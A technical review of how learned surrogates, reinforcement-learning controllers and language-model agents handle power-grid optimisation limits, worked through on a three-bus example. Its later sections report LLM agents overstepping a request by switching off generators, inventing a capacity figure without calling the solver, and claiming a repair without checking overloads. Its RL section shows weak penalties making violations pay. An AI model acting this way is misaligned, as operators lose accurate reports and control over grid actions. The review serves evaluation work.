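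The comparison used five test grids of 30 to 300 buses. Each grid had 10,000 load cases, generated by randomly varying every load by up to 20% from its reference value, and a tenth of the cases were kept for testing. The same kind of neural network was trained in several ways. The simplest version was trained to imitate the solver's answers, a second added a fixed penalty for violations, and others used average or pointwise constraints. After each prediction, a power-flow calculation supplied the voltages.

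The researchers expressed each violation as a percentage of the permitted range or, for a line, of its rating. With a voltage band of 0.95 to 1.05 pu, a 10% violation means a voltage of 0.94 or 1.06 pu. The table gives the largest violation in each test case, averaged over all cases, with the worst case in brackets.

| Grid | Imitation (%) | Imitation with penalty (%) | Average constraints (%) | Pointwise constraints (%) |
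|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 1.6 (11) | 1.1 (8) | 8.2 (13) | 1.8 (20) |
| 57 buses | 1.5 (23) | 1.1 (17) | 3.4 (24) | 1.0 (13) |
| 118 buses | 6.5 (23) | 3.4 (9) | 3.1 (11) | 2.3 (5) |
| 179 buses | 9.1 (145) | 8.7 (31) | 5.5 (14) | 4.0 (10) |
| 300 buses | 76 (858) | 952 (1,872) | 2,132 (9,575) | 19 (247) |

Pointwise constraints made little difference on the two small grids, and on the 30-bus grid they gave the worst single case of the four methods. They helped considerably on the larger grids. On the 179-bus grid, the worst case fell from 145% under plain imitation to 10%, although the dispatches cost 3.3% more than the solver's. Still, Owerko and colleagues conclude that none of their methods reliably produced permitted dispatches on the larger grids.

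The 300-bus results also show how a violation can move from one quantity to another. The fixed penalty had reduced violations on the smaller grids but made them far worse on this one. Generators broke their active-power limits by only 0.5% of the permitted range on average, while the average violation was 76% for reactive power and 114% for voltage. The power-flow calculation used the predicted active power as a fixed input, so the errors appeared in the quantities it calculated. The researchers had tuned their settings on the 118-bus grid and reused them for the 300-bus grid, which may explain part of the failure.

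On the 118-bus grid, pointwise training gave dispatches that cost 0.18% less than the solver's on average. The largest violation in each case averaged 2.3%, so at least some of this apparent saving probably came from exceeding limits.

The choice of test cases also affects these results. If 200 loads of equal size each vary independently by up to 20%, the highs and lows mostly cancel and the total usually stays within 2% of its reference value. Such a test includes almost no days of high demand everywhere, as in a heat wave. Giraud and colleagues avoid this by giving the loads a correlation of 0.75, so that they tend to rise and fall together.

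### Small voltage errors, large current errors

A surrogate that predicts the voltage at every bus leaves the currents to be worked out afterwards. If resistance is negligible, the current on a line between buses i and j is

$$|I_{ij}| = \frac{|V_i - V_j|}{x_{ij}}$$

where each V now stands for both the magnitude and the angle of the voltage. An error in the voltage difference is therefore divided by the reactance, which can be a very small number. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a branch with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, where a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu. Engineers often use 100 MVA as the reference value for power, and on that scale 50 pu at nominal voltage is 5,000 MVA, several times what a typical high-voltage line can carry. A score based on voltage alone would still rate the prediction as accurate to 1%.

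Suppose each line in the three-bus network has a reactance of 0.1 pu on the same scale. The 80 MW on line A-C is then 0.8 pu and corresponds to an angle difference of 0.08 radians between its ends. If a surrogate predicts 0.081 radians, an error of about 0.06 degrees, the calculated flow is 81 MW. The same error on the branch with a reactance of 0.0002 pu would change the calculated flow by 500 MW.

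Equal errors at both ends of a line cancel out, so accuracy at each bus matters less than accuracy in the difference between neighbouring buses. A loss function that scores each bus separately doesn't measure that difference.

Test results for other surrogates fit this pattern. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) reports violations separately for each type of limit. One graph-based network would have looked close to usable from its voltage results alone. Its median violation was 0.008 pu for voltage limits but 4.9 pu for branch thermal limits, and its median error in the active-power balance was 21 pu. Training on augmented data roughly halved the median thermal violation, to 2.5 pu, but hardly changed the voltage violation.

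Errors in the power balance can also cancel out when summed across a grid. On a 793-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues' voltage-predicting surrogate matched 99.2% of the active load system-wide, but only 89.5% when measured load by load. The load-by-load match for reactive power was 81.7%. A real grid cannot sustain such mismatches, so if an operator applied the predicted generator outputs, the flows would differ from those the surrogate had implied.

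A surrogate that predicts generator settings avoids this problem by running a power-flow solver. In the tests of Giraud and colleagues, however, it did worse on line limits. Its largest line-flow violation on the 300-bus grid was 1.20 pu, compared with 0.13 pu for the voltage-predicting design. One likely reason is that its training penalised violations of generator output and voltage settings but not of line flows, which were known only after the solver ran. The voltage-predicting network could compute line currents directly, so its training also penalised line-limit violations.

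### What DC training leaves out

Developers can also train a surrogate on solutions from DC power flow, which are quicker to produce but leave out voltage magnitude and reactive power. More examples or a larger model cannot supply this information, because even a surrogate that reproduced the DC solutions perfectly would omit it.

In the DC calculation, the dispatch of 75 MW from each generator respects every limit on the three-bus network. Now suppose that the load at C also draws 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power), as it might if it included many motors, and that both generators hold their voltage at 1 pu. The two lines to C act like a single line with a reactance X of 0.05 pu. The AC equations then give the voltage V at C as the higher solution of

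$$V^4 + (2QX - 1)V^2 + X^2(P^2 + Q^2) = 0$$

With an active load P of 1.5 pu and a reactive load Q of 1 pu, the voltage V is 0.944 pu, below the usual lower limit of 0.95. The reactive power also increases the current on the lines. Each line carries 0.955 pu, so if the 80 MW rating corresponds to a current of 0.8 pu, line A-C exceeds its rating by 19%. The DC calculation gives 75 MW per line with or without the reactive load.

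The same gap can affect a benchmark. The transmission task in *PowerZooJax* runs a DC OPF at every step and records thermal overloads and shortfalls in reserve generation, but not voltage violations. A controller with a perfect safety score on this task could therefore still push voltages outside their allowed range on a real grid. The benchmark's distribution network tasks use AC power flow and do record voltage violations.

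### Ratings and layouts that change after training

A surrogate whose only input is the load recommends the same dispatch for a given load even when the grid has changed. Suppose a hot, still afternoon lowers the rating of line A-C from 80 to 76 MW. The line carries 50 + P<sub>A</sub>/3 MW, so generator A can now supply at most 78 MW. The right dispatch is 78 MW from A and 72 MW from B, which costs 5,160 euros an hour. The surrogate still recommends 90 MW from A, which was right under the conditions in its training data but now puts 80 MW on the line and overloads it by 5%.

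A change in layout has a similar effect. If line A-B is out of service for maintenance, A can supply no more than 80 MW at the normal rating, and the learned answer of 90 MW overloads A-C by 12.5%.

Giving the surrogate more inputs helps only if those inputs vary during training. Owerko and colleagues trained networks that take line ratings, reactances and generator prices as inputs along with the loads. But they trained a separate network for each grid and varied only the loads, so the training data contained no examples of how the best dispatch changes with a line's rating.

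Real prices change daily with the bids of market participants, and an outdated price can lead to a dispatch that is safe but wasteful. If A's price rose to 60 euros per MWh, the cheapest dispatch would take all 150 MW from B. The old dispatch of 90 and 60 MW would still overload nothing, but it would cost 900 euros an hour more.

One proposed remedy is to train a single model on many different grid layouts and then apply it to new ones. *LUMINA* (2026) proposes to test whether this teaches the model physical principles that carry over to an unseen grid, so that its predictions stay within the limits there, or whether each grid needs its own specialised training. It also proposes to test whether penalties for violations still help when conditions differ from those in training, and whether errors concentrate at high load, close to capacity limits and at buses with many connections.

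The three-bus network gives a reason to expect more violations at high load. At the normal rating, generator A can supply the whole load until it reaches 120 MW, when the flow on A-C reaches its limit of 80 MW. Below that load, the flow is under the limit and small errors usually cause no violation. Above it, the cheapest dispatch always puts the flow at the limit, so a small error can cause one. A test set made up mostly of light loads would therefore make violations look rarer than they are at high load. Giraud and colleagues vary each load from 60 to 100% of nominal, with about two thirds of the values in the lower half of that range.

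Another *PowerZooJax* task tests learned controllers when a limit changes but the network layout doesn't. The controllers manage twelve devices, including batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads, on a 141-bus distribution network. They recorded no violations with a permitted voltage band of 0.94 to 1.06 pu. The researchers then narrowed the band to 0.96 to 1.04 pu without retraining the controllers. Their actions stayed the same, and voltages were outside the new band in 10% of the half-hour steps. The figure was 18% with no control at all, so the controllers still reduced violations.

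### When a violation earns a higher reward

A reinforcement-learning controller is trained to increase a reward, not to imitate a solver's answers. Developers usually discourage violations by subtracting a penalty from that reward. If the penalty is too small, the controller gets a higher reward by breaking the limit than by staying within it.

The price at which this happens is easy to find on the three-bus network, where each extra megawatt of flow on A-C saves 90 euros an hour. Suppose the reward is the negative of the generating cost, less a penalty of w euros per hour for each megawatt of overload:

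$$R = -\left(20P_A + 50P_B\right) - w \cdot \max\left(0,\; F_{AC} - 80\right)$$

With w at 60, the best policy is to run A at its full 150 MW. This overloads the line by 20 MW, saves 1,800 euros an hour and incurs a penalty of 1,200. With w above 90, the best policy is to stay within the line's rating.

A penalty on the square of the overload always leaves some overload in the optimal solution, because the first fraction of a megawatt adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the penalty is w times the square, the optimal overload is 45/w megawatts, which is 1 MW when w is 45 and 0.1 MW when w is 450. Giraud and colleagues train their surrogates with squared penalties.

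On a real grid, the break-even price varies with fuel costs and the network's layout. If B's price rose from 50 to 80 euros per MWh, each megawatt of overload would save 180 euros an hour, and a previously sufficient penalty of 100 would no longer prevent the overload. Developers who tune the weights by hand, as in the multi-objective controller described earlier, choose them for the conditions in their simulator.

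The transmission task in *PowerZooJax* shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained one controller with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and a reward that counted only operating cost. They trained another with PPO-Lagrangian, which keeps raising the penalty for violations as long as they continue. They compared both with two simple rules: switching on the cheapest generators first until there is enough capacity plus a 5% reserve, and keeping every generator on. The table gives the average daily cost in normal conditions and the share of half-hour steps with a thermal overload. In one stress test they cut all line ratings to 85%, and in another they raised demand by 15%.

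| Method | Cost (£ million per day) | Overloads, normal conditions | Overloads, lower ratings | Overloads, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, cost only | 1.58 | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Cheapest generators first | 2.89 | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.50 | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All generators on | 4.34 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The cost-only controller was the cheapest by far and the least safe. It also ran short of reserve in 7% of steps. Its violations became more frequent during training as its costs fell, so it had learned them, and longer training with the same reward would probably not remove them.

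PPO-Lagrangian eliminated the reserve shortfalls but not the overloads, even though its target was zero violations. The remaining overloads were much milder. The number of overloaded steps fell to a sixth of the cost-only figure, while the benchmark's measure of total overload fell to less than a hundredth. One would expect many small overloads from a controller that operates close to the limits. Some may also have been hard to avoid on this grid, since overloads still occurred in 3.5% of steps under the rule that kept every generator on. When the researchers lowered the line ratings, the average cost of the PPO-Lagrangian controller stayed at £3.50 million a day, which suggests that it hardly changed its decisions.

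A reward that sums spare capacity across all lines can also hide an overload. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, designed with transmission operators, in which a controller runs a simulated grid for a month in five-minute steps. The reward is a weighted sum of three parts, which cover keeping the grid running, the margin between line flows and capacities, and cost. The margin part adds up the spare capacity of all lines and counts overloads as negative, so spare capacity on some lines can offset an overload on another.

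In a sum of this kind, spare capacity on one line can offset an overload on another. The flows on lines A-C and B-C of the three-bus network always add up to 150 MW, because these lines supply the whole load. Raising A's output from 90 to 93 MW overloads A-C by 1 MW and frees 1 MW on B-C. If the margins are in megawatts, these two changes cancel in the sum, which falls only because the flow on A-B rises by 2 MW.

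*RL2Grid* also has versions of its tasks with explicit safety constraints. A cumulative constraint caps the total amount of violation over a period, while an instantaneous constraint must hold at every step. Marchesini and colleagues say instantaneous constraints describe a grid's safety requirements better, but cumulative ones are often easier to fit into existing training methods. Under a cumulative constraint, a controller can stay within its allowance for the month and still overload a line badly for an hour.

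Lowering costs can also reduce violations. In a *PowerZooJax* task on a 33-bus distribution network, a controller reduces or postpones customers' demand to cut network losses. Lower demand at busy times also keeps the voltage from dropping too far. Plain PPO cut losses by 34% and left an average of 0.0003 buses per step outside the voltage band, compared with 0.21 without control. PPO-Lagrangian did worse, cutting losses by 16% and leaving 0.017 buses per step outside the band. *PowerZooJax* attributes this to how rarely violations occurred once training was under way, which left the algorithm little information for adjusting its penalty.

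## How language-model assistants go wrong on grid tasks

A language model can do a grid calculation by writing the voltages and generator outputs itself or by calling a solver and reporting the results. Models that write the numbers themselves often describe states that no grid could be in. Agents that call a solver get the arithmetic right, but they can still give the solver the wrong problem, skip outages or claim more than the results support.

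### Models that write the numbers themselves

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can solve OPF without a solver. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, the grids had 14, 30 or 118 buses, and each experiment used 1,000 queries. Each query described the buses, loads, generators and lines as structured text. The model had to return the output of every generator and the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus.

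The researchers checked whether each generator's active power and each voltage were within their limits, and whether power balanced at each bus. Their main score, the share of these checks that the answers passed, was around 55–60% for almost every model, whatever its size or training.

A model can get that score with a physically impossible answer. The 14-bus grid has five generators, which makes 5 generator checks, 14 voltage checks and 14 balance checks. An answer that stays within every limit but balances power at no bus passes 19 of the 33, or 58%. The limits are easy to meet because the query lists them. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept 98.7% of voltages within limits on this grid but balanced power at only 7.5% of buses. QwQ, with 32 billion parameters, stayed within every limit but balanced power at only 0.4% of buses. Power cannot appear or vanish at a bus, so the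 states these models described could not exist, and their voltages don't show what voltages the proposed dispatch would produce.

The three-bus network shows how this can happen. Suppose a model returns the right dispatch, 90 MW from A and 60 MW from B, with a voltage of 1 pu and an angle of zero at every bus. Each number looks reasonable, but because the angles are equal, no power flows on any line and none of the generators' output reaches the 150 MW load at C. The answer still passes both generator checks and all three voltage checks, for a score of 62.5%.

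The score also doesn't test the thermal limits of lines, and it leaves out answers that software could not read. On the 118-bus grid, the smaller models produced no readable answers before fine-tuning.

Further training didn't solve the problem. When Bernier and colleagues fine-tuned models on solved cases, the answers became easier to read and closer to the solver's, but they passed about the same share of checks. Reinforcement learning had mixed results. For one model, the share of buses in balance rose from 10.6% to 24.6% on the 30-bus grid but fell from 3.9% to 1.4% on the 14-bus grid. Part of the reward was based on the same share of passed checks, and a model could earn more than half of that part by respecting the listed limits alone.

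These are small models, but larger ones have the same difficulty. Rojas and colleagues gave three 2026 models an easier problem, power flow, in which the generator settings are already known. They varied loads and settings at random to make 40 versions of each grid, so that the models could not recall published solutions. The table gives the average mismatch, in megawatts, between the power entering and leaving a bus when the models had no solver.

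| Model | 14 buses | 30 buses | 57 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 38.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 33.7 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 44.4 | 83.1 |

The mismatch was larger than a typical load on the standard 118-bus grid, where the average is about 36 MW per bus. Voltage magnitudes on the same grid were off by less than 0.01 pu on average, so a score based on voltage alone would have looked good. When the same models had access to a power-flow solver, their answers had almost no mismatch. This was expected, since the reference answers came from the same solver, but it confirms that the models reported the solver's numbers accurately.

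Finding violations without a solver is also hard. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models without tools on 200 deliberately difficult questions. Forty of the questions required the model to name every violated limit and the equipment affected. On average, the models got 22% of these right. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62.5%, and no other model exceeded 33%.

Some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. One asked which way active power flows on a lossless line with end voltages of 1.00 and 1.01 pu. The direction depends on the voltage angles, which the question did not give. Across the ten models, 41% of responses to unanswerable questions were correct, compared with 78% for similar questions that had an answer.

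The results are much better when a strong agent can run its own code on a small problem. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gave agents 41 types of engineering task, from fault currents to generator dispatch, and checked each solution with a program. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5, met every hard constraint on all 41 unpublished cases. However, most networks had only a few buses, and the checks used simplified models. Weaker language models made serious errors, such as reporting a fault current a thousand times too small.

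### A repair loop, step by step

Rojas and colleagues built GridDebugAgent, which repairs faults in a simulated grid. It combines GPT-4o, an older language model, with PandaPower, a power-flow program. Ordinary software first collects data on the grid and classifies the fault. The agent then diagnoses the problem, makes a change, runs a new power flow and checks for remaining violations. It repeats this until none remain or it reaches its limit of 50 rounds.

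In one published example, a user asks an agent to disconnect a line and report any voltage violations or overloads. The agent saves a copy of the network, opens the line, runs an AC power flow and compares the voltages with limits of 0.95 and 1.05 pu. Voltages at two buses are too high, at 1.07 and 1.09 pu. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators to 1.05 pu and runs the power flow again. The check now finds no voltage violations, and the agent reports that it has repaired the network.

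Rojas and colleagues tested the agent on 13 scenarios for each of three grids. They compared it with a version of the model that proposed a single change and could not run a simulation. A scenario counted as repaired only if a power flow on the final network converged and showed no violations.

| Grid | Repaired, single proposal | Repaired, loop | Violations before | Violations after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
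| 14 buses | 0% | 61.5% | 48 | 8 |
| 30 buses | 23.1% | 46.2% | 128 | 67 |
| 57 buses | 0% | 23.1% | 321 | 162 |

The loop repaired 17 of the 39 scenarios (44%), while the single proposal repaired three. The agent averaged 42.5 tool calls per scenario on the 57-bus grid, compared with 13 on the 14-bus grid, and Rojas and colleagues say that it used up its allowed rounds on larger networks. Part of the loop's advantage may come from having more attempts.

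An experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues separates the effect of feedback from the effect of more attempts. GPT-5.4 had to choose the best places to connect small generators on distribution networks of 10 to 69 buses. Without a solver, it found the best placement in 20% of cases. With a solver that could evaluate up to ten of its proposals, it succeeded in 42.5% of cases when it made all ten at once, and in 70% when it made two at a time and saw the results before each new pair.

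The language model was not always worth the extra time. A simple rule that ranked locations by load and position, with the same solver, found the best placement in 55% of cases and took a fraction of a second, while the five-round version of GPT-5.4 took more than seven minutes. But the rule's misses were worse, and its placements averaged 22% worse than the best one, compared with 3% for the model.

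### Five types of error

A solver prevents errors in the calculation, but an agent can make mistakes before and after it. The table classifies the errors that language-model assistants make, with an example of each on the three-bus network.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible numbers | 90 MW from A and 60 MW from B, with equal angles at every bus |
| Wrong tool input | The agent enters 100 MW as the rating of line A-C instead of 80 MW, so the solver takes all 150 MW from A |
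| Omitted outage | The agent tests the loss of lines A-B and A-C, but not of B-C |
| Wrong priority | The agent ranks outages by cost and leaves out the one that no dispatch can fix |
| Unsupported claim of success | The agent reports that the grid is N-1 secure after checking only the intact network |

### Bypassed solvers and wrong inputs

An agent with a solver can still make up a number if it doesn't call the solver. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to the grid. During development, a user asked how much load one bus on a 118-bus grid could take. The model, DeepSeek-R1, returned about 127 MW without calling the capacity tool, but the verified limit was 3.9 MW.

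Shamseldein then added safeguards, including a rule that sends capacity questions straight to the tool. But in a later test with the main safeguards switched off, DeepSeek-R1 called the tool for all eight capacity questions. The error is real, but eight questions are too few to show how often it occurs.

The same agent sometimes ran a study with assumed values when the request was incomplete. In an early test with a different model, DeepSeek-V3, the agent chose the right next step for none of the five requests that lacked a bus number and two of the five that lacked a megawatt value. After Shamseldein added a rule that makes the software ask for missing values, the agent handled all ten correctly. Such errors are hard to notice afterwards because the solver's result is correct for the values the agent assumed.

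Wrong inputs can also come from a model's memory. Chowdhury and colleagues put 40 questions to GPT-5.4 about how the buses in various networks connect, 30 of which required it to know the layout of a standard test grid. It answered 70% of the 40 correctly, and 97.5% when the researchers supplied verified network data. A model can still reach a wrong conclusion from good data. In *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search and analyse power-system data, many failures occurred after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

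Some tools let an agent change the limits. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes AgentiGrid, a system whose commands include changing a line's rating and the permitted voltage band. AgentiGrid then checks voltages against the changed band. This is useful in planning studies of what a stronger line would achieve, but in a control room an agent could remove a violation by raising the limit. The paper does not report that any agent did this.

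### Omitted outages and wrong priorities

Konjicija and Peleš ran AgentiGrid with four language models on a synthetic 200-bus grid based on Illinois. In one task, the agents had to test the loss of single lines and rank the most critical outages "by cost increase, voltage violation, or infeasibility". An outage is infeasible when no dispatch can then satisfy all the limits. All four agents found the costliest outage, the loss of a line to a nuclear power plant, which raised costs by 21.6%.

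The agents did worse on the more dangerous outages. At least two of these were infeasible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found neither, and GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all found the same one and missed the other. Konjicija and Peleš believe that the agents put cost before feasibility because the prompt listed cost first. This is plausible, but they don't report a run with the order reversed. They also suggest that the agents stopped too early in the list of heavily loaded lines.

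On the three-bus network, a ranking by cost would hide the worst outage. If line A-B fails, A can supply at most 80 MW, and the cheapest dispatch costs 5,100 euros an hour, 300 more than before. If A-C fails, that line's limit no longer applies, and A can supply the whole load through B for 3,000 euros an hour, provided the other two lines can carry 150 MW. If B-C fails, no dispatch works. That outage has no cost to compare, so an agent that sorts the results by cost could list A-B first and omit B-C.

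In another task, Konjicija and Peleš asked the agents to cut costs by adjusting the dispatch of a grid that was already running at its cheapest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported finding no saving. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead switched generators off, which the request did not cover, and cut costs by 36.9% and 34.9%. The saving was possible only because the grid had a lot of spare capacity in running generators, which an operator may need if another generator fails.

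### Claims that the solver does not support

In the GridDebugAgent example, the agent makes two claims that the listed calculations do not support. It attributes the voltages of 1.07 and 1.09 pu to the line outage, but it never ran a power flow with the line in service. Elsewhere in the same tutorial, a power flow on the intact 14-bus grid gives the same voltages at buses with the same numbers, so the outage probably did not cause them. The agent also reports that the network is within limits, but the listed steps include voltage checks and no check of line loading, even though the user had asked about overloads.

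An agent can also misinterpret a power flow solver's failure to converge. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) points out that such a failure does not prove that the state is physically impossible. If the agent reports it as proof of a coming collapse, an operator might disconnect customers unnecessarily, but it could be worse to dismiss a failure that does reflect an impossible state.

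Reading an agent's explanation is a poor way to find these errors, because a wrong explanation can be as fluent as a correct one. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore recalculate the physics and give no credit for the wording.

### Scoring agents against hidden answers

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents find dangerous outages. The test used eight versions of a 39-bus grid, and agents had to find the most severe of the 1,035 possible combinations of two lost branches. An agent could check 80 pairs with a power-flow tool and report 20. A separate program, hidden from the agent, had calculated the severity of all 1,035. A reported pair counted only if the agent had checked it.

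GPT-5.5 found an average of 30% of the 20 worst pairs of branches, with large differences between versions of the grid. A simple script that checked the pairs whose branches carried the most power found 52%, and random selection found 8%. However, the worst pair GPT-5.5 checked was on average 96% as severe as the worst pair overall.

Three models that the researchers ran on their own machines did much worse. Qwen3.5 followed the ranking of one screening tool and found 8% of the worst pairs, as many as a script that followed the same ranking. Mistral-Nemo used only about a third of its checks and found 1%. Command-R checked 13% but submitted a report for only one of the eight versions, so it received credit for 2%. None of the language-model agents used the tool for changing the dispatch, so the test does not show whether they could have reduced the overloads.

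Mylonas and colleagues call it a false-safe conclusion when an agent treats an unsafe case as safe without valid evidence. They measure this with

$$\text{false-safe rate} = \frac{\text{dangerous cases missing from the checked report}}{\text{all dangerous cases}}$$

The false-safe rate also counts dangerous cases that the agent never mentioned, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the agent made a false statement. In this test the dangerous cases were the worst 5%, or 52 pairs, and an agent could report only 20. Even a perfect report would therefore have a false-safe rate of 62%. Researchers can use the rate to compare agents on the same test, but it is not the probability that an agent calls a dangerous grid safe.

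The test also used DC power flow and covered only overloads and disconnected areas, not voltage. A companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), covers dynamic studies, which simulate how the grid behaves over time after a disturbance.

A hidden answer can be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's cases, three agents correctly identified the faulty section of a network, but the evaluation program marked them all wrong because it had incorrectly determined which fault sensors would register the current. Its built-in reference solver used the same code, so it produced the same wrong answer. Trashchenkov recommends checking the benchmark whenever every agent fails a task in the same way.

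### Restricting what the model can propose

*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) describes an approach between a model that writes a full solution and an agent that chooses its own tools. The model proposes switching actions in a fixed format, and grid software tests them. The actions are for a public safety power shutoff, in which a utility switches off lines in dangerous weather so that they cannot start wildfires. The remaining lines then carry more power, and opening another line can sometimes relieve an overload by redirecting power.

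The model receives a summary of the lines that are off and may propose opening (switching off) up to three more, or doing nothing. It does not write voltages or flows, so it cannot invent them. Software rejects any plan that breaks the format, opens a line that is already off, or exceeds the limit of three. The software can also calculate the effects of several valid plans and choose the best one. If none is valid, it falls back on a default such as doing nothing. Doing nothing is not always safe, because the shutoff may have left other lines overloaded.

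Chehade and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini in two stages, using scenarios on a 118-bus grid. They first trained the model to imitate the best plans under DC power flow, then trained it on 440 pairs of plans, with the plans in each pair ranked by their voltages under AC power flow.

Before fine-tuning, half of the model's plans led to an AC power flow that failed to converge. After fine-tuning, fewer than 10% did. Fine-tuning also lowered the plans' cost, measured in the DC model as generation cost plus a penalty for disconnecting customers. A small conventional neural network trained on the same scenarios had even fewer AC failures. Its typical cost was also low, but it produced very expensive plans more often than the language model did.

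Chehade and Zhu also report that the second stage improved the typical voltage result, while the worst results remained poor. Their voltage penalty adds up how far each bus is from 1 pu:

$$V_{pen} = \sum_i \left|\,|V_i| - 1\,\right|$$

The voltage penalty does not measure limit violations, and it can be higher for voltages within the limits than for voltages that break them. On the three-bus network, 0.96 pu at every bus gives a penalty of 0.12, although all three voltages are within the usual band. A voltage of 0.90 pu at C and 1 pu at the other two buses breaks the limit but gives a penalty of only 0.10. The comparison also covers only scenarios in which the AC power flow converged for both fine-tuned versions and the neural network, so it leaves out every scenario in which one of them produced a plan with no AC solution.

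## Building the limits into the model

Developers can discourage a model from violating grid limits through training, or design its computation to rule out some violations entirely. The guarantees are strongest for linear problems such as DC optimal power flow, while those for the AC equations are weaker and come with more conditions.

### Penalties and multipliers

On the three-bus network, a penalty prevents an overload of line A-C only if it exceeds 90 euros an hour per megawatt. Lagrangian dual training raises the penalty automatically until it is high enough. After each round of training, the software updates the multiplier λ, which is the current penalty:

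$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \rho \cdot \max\left(0,\; F_{AC} - 80\right)$$

Here ρ is a step size. Suppose λ starts at zero, ρ is 1, and the model learns the best dispatch for the current penalty in every round. Generator A then runs at 150 MW and overloads the line by 20 MW, so λ rises by 20 per round. After five rounds, λ reaches 100, which makes overloading unprofitable. The model lowers A to 90 MW, and λ stops rising.

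Real neural networks don't find the best dispatch for every load, so some violations remain however high the multiplier goes. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) concludes from earlier work that penalties reduce violations efficiently but don't eliminate them. It also describes using a second neural network to predict the multipliers for each load case. This could avoid the storage problem of Owerko and colleagues' pointwise training, which keeps separate multipliers for every case.

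Penalties also let developers train a model without a solver's answers. In self-supervised training, the model minimises the cost of its own dispatches plus the penalties. Developers then don't have to solve thousands of cases in advance, but they depend more heavily on the penalties. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model that minimised generation cost alone would set every generator to zero.

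Penalties hardly slow down a prediction, since they act only during training. More recent versions, including pointwise training, still can't guarantee a permitted dispatch.

### Solving for the remaining variables

Some constraints are equations, which software can solve exactly. In a method called completion, the model predicts some of the variables and the software calculates the others. On the three-bus network, the model would predict only A's output, and B would supply the rest of the 150 MW. If the model predicts 93 MW for A, then B produces 57 MW. Supply matches demand exactly, but line A-C still carries 81 MW.

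DC3, short for deep constraint completion and correction, adds a second stage. After completion, the software measures the remaining violations, calculates which change in the predicted variables would reduce them fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. It repeats this a fixed number of times. Starting from 93 MW, a suitable step size would halve the overload on A-C each time, from 1 MW to 0.5 and then 0.25. After ten steps the overload would be about 0.001 MW, which is negligible but not zero. On a large grid with many interacting limits, the steps may run out well before the violations become negligible.

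Chen and colleagues compared DC3 with several other designs on grids of 300 to 30,000 buses. The models had to solve economic dispatch, a DC problem that sets generator outputs. To create the test cases, the researchers scaled all loads together by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, then varied each load slightly. This produces more realistic high-demand days than varying each load independently.

With self-supervised training and 200 correction steps, DC3 balanced supply and demand in every test case on the 300-bus grid, but in only 6% of cases on a 6,470-bus model of the French grid and 52% on the 30,000-bus grid. Balance probably failed after completion because the comparison kept every generator within its limits, and supply falls short if software cuts a calculated output back to the generator's maximum. The mismatches were small, averaging at most 0.11 pu (11 MW on the usual scale) among the unbalanced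 cases on the grids with more than 1,000 buses. DC3 was also typically 10 to 30 times slower than the other networks on grids with more than 6,000 buses, and it needed a lot of tuning.

Completion also requires the same set of predicted variables every time, but on a real grid that set can become unsuitable when the layout changes or different generators are running. For AC problems, completion means running a power-flow solver. Giraud and colleagues' first design does this, and its dispatches still overloaded lines in their 2025 tests.

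### Moving to the nearest permitted point

Projection replaces a prediction with the closest dispatch that respects the limits. If the model's prediction is the vector p̂, the software solves

$$\min_{p} \; \lVert p - \hat{p} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to all the limits}$$

If the model predicts 93 MW from A and 57 MW from B, the method changes the dispatch to 90 and 60 MW. It also works when the predicted supply doesn't match demand. If the model predicts 90 and 50 MW, the nearest balanced dispatch is 95 and 55 MW, but that would overload line A-C. The nearest dispatch that meets demand without overloading the line is again 90 and 60 MW.

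Projection leaves a permitted dispatch unchanged, even if a cheaper one exists. For example, it would not alter a prediction of 80 and 70 MW, which costs 5,100 euros an hour, 300 more than necessary. Projection also has no solution when no dispatch is permitted. This happens after the loss of line B-C, when no dispatch keeps A-C within its rating.

The main disadvantage of projection is that it requires solving an optimisation problem each time, which the model was supposed to avoid. Chen and colleagues tested projection added after training on a 9,241-bus grid. Without it, a plain neural network's dispatches scored 44% worse than the optimum, counting generation cost and penalties for violations. Projection reduced the gap to 3.2%, while a model trained together with its own repair step had a gap of 0.3%. Training with the repair step lets the model learn which predictions lead to a low-cost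 dispatch after repair, whereas projection alone can only move a poor prediction a short distance.

Projection is harder for AC problems because the set of permitted AC states isn't convex. A solver can stop at a point that is closer to the model's output than its immediate neighbours are, but isn't the closest permitted point overall. It can also fail to find a permitted point at all.

### Training against tighter limits

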